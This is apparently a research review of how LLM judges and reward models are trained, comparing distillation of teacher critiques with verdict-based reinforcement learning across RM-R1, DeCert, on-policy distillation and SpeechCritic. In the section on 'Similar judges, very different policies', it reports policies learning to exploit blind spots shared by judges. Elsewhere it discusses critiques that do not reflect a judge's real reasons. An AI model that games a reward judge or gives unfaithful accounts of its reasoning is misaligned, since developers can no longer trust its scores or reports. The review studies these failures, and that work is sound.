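Li and colleagues also added an irrelevant sentence to the requests, repeating it eight times in those with highly rated images and writing it once in the others. The model learned to give longer requests higher scores. Similarly, a judge trained on human preferences for longer answers could learn to reward length while praising clarity in its critique.

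## What changes when distillation comes before reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen critiques that a judge already writes some of the time. During training, RM-R1 (Chen et al.) samples seven judgments for each pair of answers. If the judge mentions the decisive flaw in 1 percent of its attempts, there is a 7 percent chance that any of the seven will mention it. If copying a teacher's critiques first raises that rate to 20 percent, the chance becomes 79 percent. RM-R1 distils first for this reason. It reports that weaker models trained by reinforcement learning alone often fail to discover good criteria for judging chat responses.

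Distillation might teach the judge to give good reasons, and reinforcement learning might then favor the ones that lead to correct verdicts. But the judge might also copy the teacher's phrases during distillation and then learn to reach its verdicts without relying on them.

### RM-R1's two stages

Chen and colleagues started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Instruct models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote critiques and verdicts for nearly 9,000 pairs of answers. About a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, mostly on harder chat questions. For these pairs, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 Claude's failed critique and the correct verdict, and o3 wrote a new critique supporting that verdict. The paper's main text describes the teacher models as justifying a known preference for every pair, but its appendix describes this only for the quarter that o3 corrected.

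Claude reached the verdict itself in about three quarters of the critiques, and o3 wrote the rest to defend the verdict given by the label. The o3 critiques mostly cover the harder chat questions, where the student most needs an example of how to decide. Some of the labels may also be wrong or arbitrary, in which case o3 had to defend a verdict that Claude had sensibly rejected.

Auto-J's developers discarded GPT-4's failed judgments. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) goes further with what it calls label-blind distillation. Its teacher sees neither the label nor the competing answer while it judges, and a filter then keeps or drops each critique without rewriting it. The paper argues that a student can reproduce a text only from information in its own input. The drawback is that filtering removes the pairs the teacher gets wrong, whereas RM-R1 keeps them.

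RM-R1 prompts the judge to classify the question first. For mathematics, code and other reasoning questions, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. For chat questions, it writes and justifies a list of criteria with percentage weights, then evaluates the answers against these criteria, using quotations.

The second stage uses GRPO on about 64,000 pairs, with a reward $R$ of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Training pushes up

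$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{distilled}}).$$

The reference model in the penalty is now the distilled judge, so the penalty favours critiques like those the judge copied from its teachers. The penalty is weak, because $\beta$ is only 0.001, but it is the only part of the objective that directly preserves the reasons in those critiques.

### The argument for a second stage

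Chen and colleagues also argue that distillation alone can leave a judge with a shortcut, such as always picking the longer answer. Suppose the longer answer is better in 98 percent of the distillation pairs but only 85 percent of the pairs used for reinforcement learning. Replacing the shortcut with a reliable method would reduce the judge's imitation error by only 0.02, but would raise its expected reward by 0.15 (counting 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one). Reinforcement learning therefore provides a stronger training signal against the shortcut.

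The argument needs $\varepsilon < \delta$. Chen and colleagues derive this by assuming that developers keep only high-quality examples for distillation and that the shortcut fails more often on the rest. If a share $\alpha$ of all examples passes the filter, and the shortcut fails on a share $\lambda$ of the discarded ones, then

$$\delta - \varepsilon = (1-\alpha)(\lambda - \varepsilon),$$

which is positive whenever $\lambda > \varepsilon$. RM-R1 doesn't fit this assumption well, because o3 rewrote the failed critiques and so kept the hard pairs in the distillation set. The argument is also only about verdicts. A judge could stop relying on length and still write the same critiques as before.

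### What each stage adds to accuracy

Chen and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time to the 32-billion-parameter model and tested it on RewardBench.

| Training | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| The same, with written criteria | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
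| The same, with question categories | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| The same, after distillation (RM-R1) | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning alone provided 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, the new prompts 1.3, and distillation 0.6. Chen and colleagues conclude that distillation improves performance "across all axes", but accuracy on reasoning questions fell by 1.1 points. Most of the benefit was on ordinary chat, where accuracy rose by 3 points. This gain, about 11 of the category's 358 comparisons, only reversed most of the drop that reinforcement learning had caused.

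Distillation looks more valuable in a second experiment, which used only the distillation data, about 9,000 pairs. One copy of the model learned to reproduce the teachers' critiques and verdicts, and another learned only the verdicts.

| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 76.6 |
| Critiques and verdicts, 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 | 79.2 |
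| Verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 77.4 |
| RM-R1, all pairs | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 |

Training on a teacher's critiques raised the average by 2.6 points, or 2.3 when recalculated from the three columns. About three quarters of the gain came from RMB, a large benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, and almost none from RewardBench. Training on nine thousand critiques also raised the average more than training on verdicts for the whole dataset. A teacher's critiques are therefore a more useful training signal than labels alone when examples are few.

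On RewardBench, the only benchmark with results for every method, distillation alone scored 89.0, reinforcement learning with the full prompt scored 90.8, and the combination scored 91.4. Reinforcement learning used far more pairs than distillation, so its higher score doesn't show that it is the better method. Combining the two added only 0.6 points over reinforcement learning alone on this benchmark.

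### Does the first stage need a teacher?

The training curves for the 14-billion-parameter model suggest that distillation also makes training more stable. Without distillation, the judge's outputs grew steadily longer, and its reward dropped sharply near the end of training. Chen and colleagues suspect that this run overfitted. After distillation, the outputs started long, shortened for a while and then grew again, while the reward rose smoothly.

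Each curve shows a single run, and the two runs had different rewards. The judge without distillation earned one point for a correct verdict and another for the correct format, so a collapse in its formatting could also have caused the drop. *Optimizing Generative Ranking Relevance via Reinforcement Learning in Xiaohongshu Search* (2025) reports a similar problem with a model that scores how relevant a post is to a search on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. After reinforcement learning from scratch, the model often could not follow the required steps, so the developers distilled first, keeping only reasoning that ended in the correct label.

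A judge may be able to get this stability without a teacher. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, trained judges that can run Python code while they evaluate answers, for example to count words. They trained one version on about 10,000 judgments from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash before reinforcement learning. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, began with reinforcement learning. They then sampled its judgments, kept short ones with correct verdicts and working code, fine-tuned the original model on them, and repeated the cycle.

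TIR-Judge-Zero matched the distilled version overall and beat it by 1.2 percent at 4 billion parameters. It still had supervised fine-tuning between rounds of reinforcement learning, but on text it had written itself. So examples of successful judgments may be enough to prepare a judge for reinforcement learning, wherever they come from. Their source could matter more for the critique than for accuracy. A judge's own successful critiques contain reasons it could already produce, while a teacher's may mention errors the student can't detect. Xu and colleagues compared the judges' accuracy, so their result doesn't show which critiques are more faithful.

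### The sickle-cell example

Chen and colleagues use one example, again from the 14-billion-parameter model, to illustrate how distillation affects critiques. A user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. Answer A lists 11 symptoms without explanation. Answer B lists seven, explains each and recommends seeing a doctor.

The judge trained only by reinforcement learning chose relevance, comprehensiveness and clarity as its criteria. It picked answer A for its wide range of symptoms and judged answer B's explanation possibly unnecessary. RM-R1, which was distilled before reinforcement learning, gave accuracy the highest weight, 40 percent. It picked B because it judged that two symptoms listed in A, "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss", are not typical of the disease. Chen and colleagues treat B as correct and say distillation taught RM-R1 to choose criteria that suit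 the question.

The criteria are better, since accuracy matters more than tidiness in medical advice, but RM-R1's use of them is less impressive. Vision loss is a known complication of sickle-cell disease, because the misshapen cells can block blood vessels in the eye. RM-R1 also called B's list more representative, although B leaves out jaundice and swollen hands and feet, which are well-known signs that A includes.

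The student may have learned to allege factual errors without being able to check them. This is one example, chosen by the people who built the judge, so it can't show how often either judge behaves this way. It does show that writing better criteria and checking answers better are separate skills. Chen and colleagues also describe RM-R1 as faithfully following its criteria, but they didn't change the criteria to see whether the verdict would change too.

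### Similar judges, very different policies

A judge's accuracy doesn't show what will happen when the judge supplies the reward for another model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens with and without distillation.

Their teacher was OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which scored responses to ordinary requests from 0 to 9. The students were Qwen3 models. The main judges first copied the teacher's reasoning and scores for about 164,000 responses, then went through GRPO. The comparison judges had only GRPO. For a judge's score $\hat{s}$ and the teacher's score $s$, the reward was

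$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81},$$

or −1 if the judge gave no valid score. Both kinds of judge therefore learned from the teacher's scores, but only the distilled ones saw its reasons.

For the distilled judges, the second stage mainly repaired formatting. It cut the share of malformed outputs, such as text that repeated itself without stopping, from between 5 and 10 percent to below 1 percent. The reward formula helps explain this, because a malformed output loses far more reward than a slightly inaccurate score. A score that is off by one point still earns 0.99, and one that is off by three earns 0.89. These judges are therefore mostly products of distillation, and the verdict reward provided little incentive to change their critiques.

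Liu and colleagues next used each judge to train three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had the teacher score the trained policies' responses to 1,000 new requests. The table shows these scores alongside each judge's agreement with the teacher on 738 responses. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, correcting for chance, and is 100 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge | Training | Agreement with the teacher | Policies' scores from the teacher |
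|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Declined |
| 4 billion | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | Became very high |
| 8 billion | Reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Declined |
| 8 billion | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 89.34 | Became very high |
| 14 billion | Scores only, no written reasoning | 87.82 | Declined |
| 14 billion | The same, with the teacher's criteria | 89.72 | Declined |

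Every policy eventually earned nearly the highest possible reward from the judge used to train it. Only those trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter distilled judges also earned very high scores from the teacher. Agreement can't explain this difference, because the two 4-billion-parameter judges are less than one point apart in agreement, and the 14-billion-parameter judge with the teacher's criteria has the highest agreement.

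Liu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on shorter reasoning from the teacher. Its agreement was 85.99, the same as that of the judge trained only with reinforcement learning. Policies trained with it scored higher with the teacher than policies trained with a judge that had learned from even shorter reasoning, most clearly when the policy started from Qwen2.5. They scored lower than policies trained with the judge that had learned from long reasoning. Copying the teacher's reasoning therefore seems to matter even when it doesn't raise agreement, and long reasoning helps more than short.

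When Liu and colleagues used a distilled 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the teacher's scores for the policies still fell, though less than with a judge of the same size that wrote no reasoning.

### Does distillation pass on the teacher's blind spots?

On inspection, Liu and colleagues found that the most successful policies had learned to exploit weaknesses shared by the teacher and other language-model judges, so the high scores don't mean that the policies wrote good responses.

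This changes what the experiment shows, because it measured quality by the teacher's score. Suppose a response deserves a 2. If the distilled judge and the teacher share a weakness, both may give it a 9. A policy trained against the distilled judge will learn to write such responses, and its scores from the teacher will rise. A judge trained only by reinforcement learning may have different weaknesses. A policy trained against that judge would learn to write responses that the judge scores 9 and the teacher scores 2. The result in the table is what we would expect if distillation had passed on the teacher's weaknesses along with its criteria.

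Liu and colleagues instead argue that access to the teacher's reasoning is essential because it supervises the process of judging as well as the result. Their findings also fit a third explanation, in which the distilled judges are simply harder to fool. The policies improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then very quickly, as if finding a weakness had taken a long search. If distillation removed the weaknesses that were easy to find, only those common to many judges would have remained. The policies also succeeded with judges outside the experiment, which supports this explanation because those judges had no part in the distillation.

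Showing the exploiting responses to the judges trained only by reinforcement learning could separate the explanations. If those judges gave the responses low scores, the weakness would probably have come from training on the teacher's reasoning. If they also gave them high scores, the weakness probably existed before distillation.

The teacher's criteria alone don't seem to produce the effect. Liu and colleagues gave the 14-billion-parameter judge the teacher's list of criteria for each request, and the policies trained with that judge still declined. But the teacher wrote these lists before seeing any response, and the judge wrote no reasoning of its own, so the judge could learn the teacher's criteria without learning how the teacher applied them to a particular response.

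A judge can also pass on a blind spot through its verdicts alone. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with judges' verdicts as the reward. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. One model trained with this judge then refused to answer 98 percent of new questions of this kind that it had previously answered correctly. The judge's knowledge of individual answers hardly transferred. Four judges from different laboratories had the same blind spot, so a majority vote didn't remove it.

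Yue and Vance studied policies, not students learning to judge. If a teacher's verdicts also pass its general doubts on to judges, then reinforcement learning on a teacher's scores can transmit blind spots too, and Liu and colleagues' two kinds of judge would differ only in how many blind spots they inherited. In that case, a developer couldn't avoid the problem just by withholding the teacher's critiques.

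A judge with a blind spot can also write a faithful critique. If the teacher wrongly gives a response a high score, and the student copies both the score and the reasoning, the student's critique may state exactly why it gave that score. An auditor who reads the critique would learn the judge's real reason and could object to it, but would miss the problem if they relied on the teacher to check the critique.

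### Released judges with different training histories

Lai and colleagues measured spurious correctness in three released judges with 32 billion parameters. Two are versions of RM-R1. The first started from Qwen2.5-Instruct and was trained to copy the judging critiques described above. The second started from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on 800,000 general examples, mostly reasoning, and was then trained only with reinforcement learning on verdicts. The third judge, the RRM from *Reward Reasoning Model*, started from the same DeepSeek model and was also trained only with reinforcement learning.

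| Judge | Distillation before reinforcement learning | Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | Spurious correctness: HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, from Qwen | Judging critiques | 75.1% | 32.9% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| RM-R1, from DeepSeek | General reasoning | 73.2% | 50.7% | 25.0% | 46.5% |
| RRM | General reasoning | 74.7% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

The three judges were about equally accurate, but the one trained to copy judging critiques gave the reference reasons most often on all three test sets. This fits the idea that a judge learns to give good reasons through distillation and still gives them after reinforcement learning.

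The last two rows show that this evidence is weak. The judges in those rows have the same starting model and the same kind of training history, yet they differ by 8.3, 11.7 and 15.9 points. The two versions of RM-R1, which have different training histories, differ by 17.8, 6.7 and 16.5 points. The RM-R1 gap is clearly larger only on HelpSteer3.

Several other differences could explain the results:

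- The prompt for the Qwen version of RM-R1 demands criteria, quotations and an evaluation. The DeepSeek version's prompt only asks it to evaluate the answers and give a verdict, and the RRM has a third prompt.
- The DeepSeek-based judges think at length before their final explanation. Lai and colleagues don't specify whether they graded that thinking or only the final text, which may be vaguer.
- The RRM's training data came from about 420,000 pairs, and RM-R1's from about 73,000.
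- Claude and o3 may explain preferences in much the same way as Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference reasons. A student of theirs would then match the references more easily.

Scores for the starting models are also missing, so it is unclear whether any of the three judges got better or worse during training. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a much smaller model without special training as a judge, missed the reference reasons for 34.9 percent of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, a rate almost as good as that of the better version of RM-R1. The choice of starting model can evidently matter as much as any later training.

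The amount of each kind of training also varies. RM-R1 was trained to copy about 8,700 critiques, then trained with reinforcement learning on 64,000 pairs. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, by a different group (Chen and colleagues), uses more examples for distillation than for reinforcement learning, with 20,000 copied evaluations and 5,000 comparisons. It also rewards the judge's assessment of individual criteria. Both use distillation followed by reinforcement learning, but a verdict reward has much more opportunity to change the critiques in RM-R1.

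### Whether the verdict depends on the copied reasons

None of these studies altered a judge's critique to see whether its verdict would change. Their evidence about causal dependence is indirect.

In RM-R1, the 32-billion-parameter judge scored 72.0 on RMB after it was trained to copy critiques. Chen and colleagues then trained a copy of it on the full dataset to give verdicts without critiques, and its score fell to 65.4, slightly below that of a judge that had never seen a critique. So the judge lost what it had gained from distillation on this benchmark when it stopped writing critiques. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges*, 8-billion-parameter judges also agreed with the teacher more when they wrote more reasoning. Agreement was 79.88 for the judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning, 85.99 with 200 tokens and 89.34 with 982.

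Both results suggest that writing helps these judges decide, but neither shows which part of the writing matters. A judge might compare the answers properly in its long text and then state criteria that played no part in the comparison. The judges with and without critiques were also trained differently.

RM-R1's format would make this fairly easy to test. In the sickle-cell example, a researcher could keep both answers but reverse the weights, giving accuracy 10 percent and clarity 40, then let the judge write the rest of its evaluation. If accuracy decided the verdict, this should make the judge noticeably more likely to pick A, or at least less certain of B. If the verdict stayed the same whatever the weights were, the judge would have copied the practice of listing criteria without using them to decide. Running the test after distillation and again after reinforcement learning would show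 whether the second stage strengthens or weakens the link between the stated criteria and the verdict.

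## Which training methods lie between copying and verdict rewards?

Distillation trains a judge on critiques written by a stronger model, while outcome reinforcement learning has the judge write its own critiques but rewards only the verdict. Several methods try to avoid both problems. Some sample several judgments and train the judge to prefer the better ones. In on-policy distillation, the judge writes the critique and a teacher model rates each token. Other methods keep reinforcement learning but make the reward depend on a stronger model's rating of the judge's reasoning.

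### Choosing among sampled judgments

The simplest of these methods needs no teacher model. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) had Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct judge each pair of answers eight times. They matched judgments that reached the correct verdict with ones that didn't, then used direct preference optimization to train the model to favour the correct ones. Sometimes all eight judgments agree, which leaves nothing to match, so the researchers also told the model which answer had won, once truthfully and once falsely, and had it write a critique each time. The resulting judge, Con-J, learns only from its own text, though it wrote some of that text after being given a verdict.

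Ye and colleagues argue that copying correct judgments isn't enough. For some questions, the correct judgment is "Answer 1 has a logical error, so answer 2 is better", and for others it is the same sentence with the answers swapped. A student model that copies both may learn the sentence pattern without learning when each version applies. Training that contrasts a correct and an incorrect judgment of the same question puts more weight on the difference between them.

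In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) started with 707 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and then tried two ways of improving the judge. In the first, a second model was given a verdict and wrote reasoning to support it. This model supplied a wrong judgment for contrast when the judge had been right, and a correct one when the judge had been wrong. The judge therefore learned from reasoning written to fit the correct label on exactly the pairs it had got wrong. The second method used GRPO with a reward based mainly on the verdict, and it scored slightly higher on RewardBench, with 84.1 percent against 83.2 for a Llama model and 85.3 against 83.3 for a Qwen model.

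The method that Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CompassJudger-2*, describe is closer to distillation. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes eight judgments of a pair, a filter keeps those with the correct verdict, and a smaller student copies them. The training adds an extra loss at the verdict token:

$$\max\big(0,\ \gamma - \log p(v^*) + \log p(v^-)\big),$$

where $v^*$ is the correct verdict and $v^-$ the wrong one. With $\gamma = 10$, the loss reaches zero only when the correct verdict is about 22,000 times as probable as the wrong one. This addresses the complaint that one verdict token gets lost among hundreds of critique tokens. It raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average on four benchmarks from 69.9 to 72.1, with most of the gain on RMB. But a student can become surer of its verdict by reading the answers, without paying more attention to its critique.

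When Qwen2.5-7B revised its answers using critiques from CompassJudger-2, its average score on three chat benchmarks rose from 50.3 to 52.3. With critiques from another judge of the same size, the average fell to 48.2.

Con-J, Think-J and CompassJudger-2 all sort judgments by their verdicts, so, like a verdict reward, they don't distinguish a sound critique from one with little substance that reaches the same verdict.

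### DeCert: comparing critiques with the same verdict

Sun and colleagues designed their method, DeCert, to tell such critiques apart. They took about 12,000 pairs of answers from HelpSteer3. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote three judgments and Qwen3-8B wrote five. Automated checkers then scored each critique from 0 to 1 on three qualities:

- Soundness is whether the critique's claims are true of the answers and its conclusions follow from them.
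- Coverage is how many of the important issues it raises, weighted by importance. A language model lists up to six issues without seeing any critique.
- Verdict support is whether the critique's verified comparisons justify the verdict, even on the worst assumption about every criterion that they leave open.

The overall score is the geometric mean,

$$Q = (S_{\text{soundness}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{support}})^{1/3},$$

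which a single very low score can drag down.

In the earlier example of the two refund emails, email A keeps to the 80-word limit and gives the booking number, while email B does neither. Suppose that two critiques both choose A. One gives these two reasons. The other mentions the word limit but then praises A for including a seat number, which isn't there. For general requests, DeCert weights correctness and instruction-following at 30 percent each, completeness at 25 percent and clarity at 15 percent.

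| Quality | Critique with the real reasons | Critique with the invented seat number |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | 1 | $0.1^{0.25} = 0.56$, if the checker rates the invented claim at 0.1 |
| Coverage, with importance 3 for the limit and 2 for the booking number | 5/5 = 1 | 3/5 = 0.6 |
| Margin for A on the worst assumption | 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.10 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |
| Support, (1 + margin)/2 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
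| Overall | 0.82 | 0.47 |

The scores differ by more than 0.25, the default threshold, so the two critiques would become a training pair.

The better critique gets only 0.55 for support because it doesn't discuss correctness or clarity. If it had also declared a tie on both, and the checkers had agreed, its support would have been 0.775. Yet the prompt allows a judge to omit criteria on which the answers don't differ. The scoring therefore favours critiques that cover every criterion, even when some are irrelevant.

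A published example shows the kind of error that DeCert can catch. The question is how many hours light takes to travel $7.15 \times 10^{12}$ metres. Answer A correctly gives 6.62 hours. Answer B divides by 3,600 where it should multiply and gets about five minutes. Both critiques choose A, but one calls B's conclusion "factually correct" and prefers A mainly for using a standard value for the speed of light. That critique scores 0.488, while the one that finds the conversion error scores 0.981.

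Both critiques get full marks for support, even though the weaker one scores only 0.232 for soundness. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, under which conclusions that rest on bad claims shouldn't count toward support. In practice, the support score may reflect only whether the stated conclusions match the verdict.

### What the same-verdict pairs add

Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to copy the highest-scoring judgments. They then applied direct preference optimization to about 8,000 pairs. In roughly 3,000 of those pairs, both critiques had the same correct verdict.

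Adding the same-verdict pairs to training based only on correct verdicts raised the share of test pairs that the Llama judge got right in both orders from 46.7 to 52.9 percent on RM-Bench and from 39.1 to 42.6 percent on JudgeBench. In a separate comparison, a measure of agreement with human reasons was 0.206 before training, 0.221 after training without the same-verdict pairs and 0.262 after training with them. Nearly three quarters of the improvement in agreement therefore came from adding pairs whose two members would have received the same verdict reward, although some of that gain may reflect the extra training examples.

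The accuracy gain disappeared when Sun and colleagues replaced the geometric mean with an ordinary average. The RM-Bench result fell to 43.0 percent, below the result without any same-verdict pairs. Yet the two formulas were about equally good at detecting flaws the researchers had planted in critiques. For example, the geometric mean detected 89.5 percent of fabricated evidence, and the average detected 86.5 percent.

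The coverage score also depends on poor lists of issues, written by GPT-4o-mini. In a test, the model found only 29 percent of the issues that people had identified, and only 32 percent of the issues it listed matched theirs. A critique can therefore lose points for leaving out something unimportant, or get full marks while missing an issue a person would have noticed.

DeCert's best evidence about the content of critiques is an edit test. The researchers made a small edit to one answer in each of about 1,000 pairs, altering an important issue, and checked whether the new critique reflected the edit. The share of critiques that did rose from 64.5 to 88.9 percent for Llama and from 87.2 to 93.4 percent for Qwen. The share that repeated a claim the edit had made false fell from 34.0 to 11.1 percent for Llama and from 30.5 to 7.3 percent for Qwen.

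But the refund judge that always picks the first email would also pass this test. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their analyses "do not establish that these rationales faithfully reflect the model's latent decision process".

After training, the Llama judge kept its verdict when the answers swapped places in 74.2 percent of cases, up from 61.2, and the Qwen judge did so in 81.4 percent, up from 67.9. Answer order, which critiques rarely mention as an influence, therefore had less effect on verdicts, though it still changed about a quarter of the Llama judge's.

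The same-verdict pairs also give the judge a small incentive to use its critique. Write $c^+$ for the better critique, $c^-$ for the worse one, $v$ for their shared verdict, $z$ for the question and answers, and $\pi_0$ for the judge before this stage. Direct preference optimization increases

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(c^+ \mid z)}{\pi_0(c^+ \mid z)} - \log\frac{\pi(c^- \mid z)}{\pi_0(c^- \mid z)}\right] + \left[\log\frac{\pi(v \mid z, c^+)}{\pi_0(v \mid z, c^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(v \mid z, c^-)}{\pi_0(v \mid z, c^-)}\right].$$

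The second bracket grows if the verdict becomes more probable after the good critique than after the bad one. A judge whose verdict doesn't depend on its critique can't increase this bracket, but it can still satisfy the objective through the first bracket, which covers hundreds of tokens.

DeCert therefore directly addresses the worry that verdict rewards strip critiques of substance. It does much less about the possibility that copied critiques are disconnected from the student's verdict. The Llama judge wrote none of the judgments it learned from, so for that judge DeCert is still distillation with better-chosen examples.

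### On-policy distillation

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to continue the teacher's text, but when it judges alone it has to continue its own. Suppose it wrongly writes that email B gives the booking number. A good teacher rarely makes that mistake, so the training data contains few examples of how to continue after it. The student may then build the rest of its critique on the error.

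On-policy distillation removes this mismatch by having the student write the training text. The teacher reads that text and computes how probable it would have made each token. As *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) puts it, the student determines where the supervision applies and the teacher supplies the target probabilities. In the common form that *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) describes, the signal for token $y_t$ is

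$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

In "B includes the booking number", if the student gives "includes" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.02, the signal is −3.4, and training makes the word less probable there. Unlike a verdict reward, this signal differs from token to token.

This could also tie the student's verdicts more closely to its critiques. A teacher's critiques rarely conflict with the answers being judged, but the student's sometimes will. The teacher's probabilities at the verdict token reflect how much weight it gives to the student's critique and how much to the answers themselves. The student can learn this weighting from a teacher that uses critiques sensibly, but if the teacher ignores them, the student will learn to ignore them too.

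On-policy distillation doesn't solve the problem of errors that the student can't see. In the earlier example, a student that couldn't detect factual errors learned to allege them in 70 percent of long answers, as often as its teacher. The signal above minimizes a different quantity, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises the student heavily for writing what the teacher considers very unlikely. If the teacher is 99 percent sure in every case, the student's best rate $q$ satisfies

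$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = 0.7 \ln\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.3 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 1.84,$$

so $q$ is about 0.86. The student would allege errors even more often than its teacher.

The teacher can also be wrong. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation*, point out that a teacher may give a high probability to a plausible but incorrect solution, or a low one to a correct solution that takes a different route. Their method checks the final answer to decide when to trust the teacher, and they tested it on reasoning and coding problems. Verdict labels could provide the same check when training a judge, but they wouldn't show whether the teacher's reasons were good.

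Su and colleagues applied on-policy distillation to text judges in RM-OPD. They used GRPO to train separate teachers for mathematics, code and safety, then had each one grade the student's critiques in its own field. Across 12 test sets, a student that started from a DeepSeek model averaged 79.5 percent, compared with 79.1 for the specialist teachers and 65.5 for the model before training. But the teachers had learned from verdict rewards. If that training had made their critiques vaguer, the student would pick up the vagueness through their token-by-token grading. Su and colleagues report accuracy and length, so their results don't show whether this happened.

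### SpeechCritic: three kinds of training compared

*SpeechCritic* compares copying, on-policy distillation and verdict rewards on one task. The judge receives an English recording and two Japanese versions. It picks the better version overall, compares the two on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio defects, and gives reasons. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the training judgments, using hints the researchers had calibrated on about 300 human comparisons. The student model was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B.

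During on-policy distillation, the teacher could also see written notes on the evidence in each comparison, which the student never received. For reinforcement learning, the best-performing reward gave credit for the correct overall verdict and, only when that was correct, for the verdicts on the five qualities. It didn't score the critique itself.

| Training | Overall verdicts correct | F1 on the five qualities |
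|---|---|---|
| Copying Gemini's judgments | 69.5% | 52.4 |
| On-policy, teacher fine-tuned for the task | 71.7% | 52.2 |
| On-policy, larger general teacher (Qwen3) | 73.8% | 44.6 |
| The same Qwen3 teacher without the notes | 56.8% | 37.5 |
| Copying, then verdict rewards | 71.8% | 47.6 |
| On-policy, then verdict rewards | 73.9% | 52.9 |

The larger teacher produced better overall verdicts but worse judgments of the individual qualities. Without its notes, overall accuracy fell by 17 points. Much of this teacher's value therefore came from information the student didn't have, so it is again unclear whether the student can detect in the audio the qualities it learns to describe.

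A smaller experiment suggests that these students don't need critiques to reach their verdicts. A student trained on Gemini's verdicts and critiques got 70.7 percent of overall verdicts right, as did one trained on the verdicts alone. Each result comes from a single training run.

Human listeners heard the recordings, then compared critiques written before and after training with verdict rewards. Both critiques in each pair supported the same overall verdict. Listeners judged the later critique better at citing accurate, specific evidence in 11 cases and the earlier one better in 1, with no meaningful difference in 16. *SpeechCritic* concludes that verdict rewards can improve critiques' grounding in evidence. If so, such rewards don't always make critiques less substantive. However, the reward was unusually informative, because a verdict that B has better timing is already close to a reason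 for preferring B.

The listeners were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated some comparisons, the overall preference stayed the same only 27 percent of the time, which is no better than choosing at random among the three options. Agreement on the more specific questions ranged from 41 to 64 percent.

In another comparison, listeners judged which of two students wrote better-grounded critiques. The student of the larger Qwen3 teacher beat the student of the fine-tuned teacher 13 to 2, with 10 ties. The preferred critiques were about 50 percent longer, and their advantage appeared mainly where a verdict on one of the qualities was wrong or both judges had picked the wrong overall winner. *SpeechCritic* warns that listeners may have been responding to length or persuasiveness rather than grounding.

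The same doubt applies to the 11-to-1 result, since it came from the same panel and question. A firmer test would be to plant a known defect, such as a cut-off word, in one recording and check which critiques mention it.

### Does grading the reasons bring imitation back?

Lai and colleagues' R-Align rewards a correct verdict only if the critique also gives the reference critique's main reasons. The judge therefore learns to imitate the teacher's reasons, but it can use any wording. A valid reason that the reference leaves out earns no reward.

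Such a reward can encourage unfounded criticism even more than copying does. Suppose again that the reference critiques allege factual errors in 70 percent of long answers and that the student can't detect them. Alleging an error matches the reference 70 percent of the time and alleging none matches it 30 percent of the time, so the student gets the most reward by alleging an error in every long answer. A penalty for moving away from the original judge would weaken this effect, and a student that can detect the errors would get more reward by checking for them.

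R-Align therefore discourages hollow critiques but doesn't ensure that the student can detect the problems it describes, or that its verdict depends on them. DeCert avoids part of the problem by checking claims against the answers instead of a reference, but its coverage score still rewards agreement with GPT-4o-mini about which issues matter. Wang and colleagues used human experts' reasons in their reward, which changes whose reasons the judge imitates but still rewards it for guessing them correctly.
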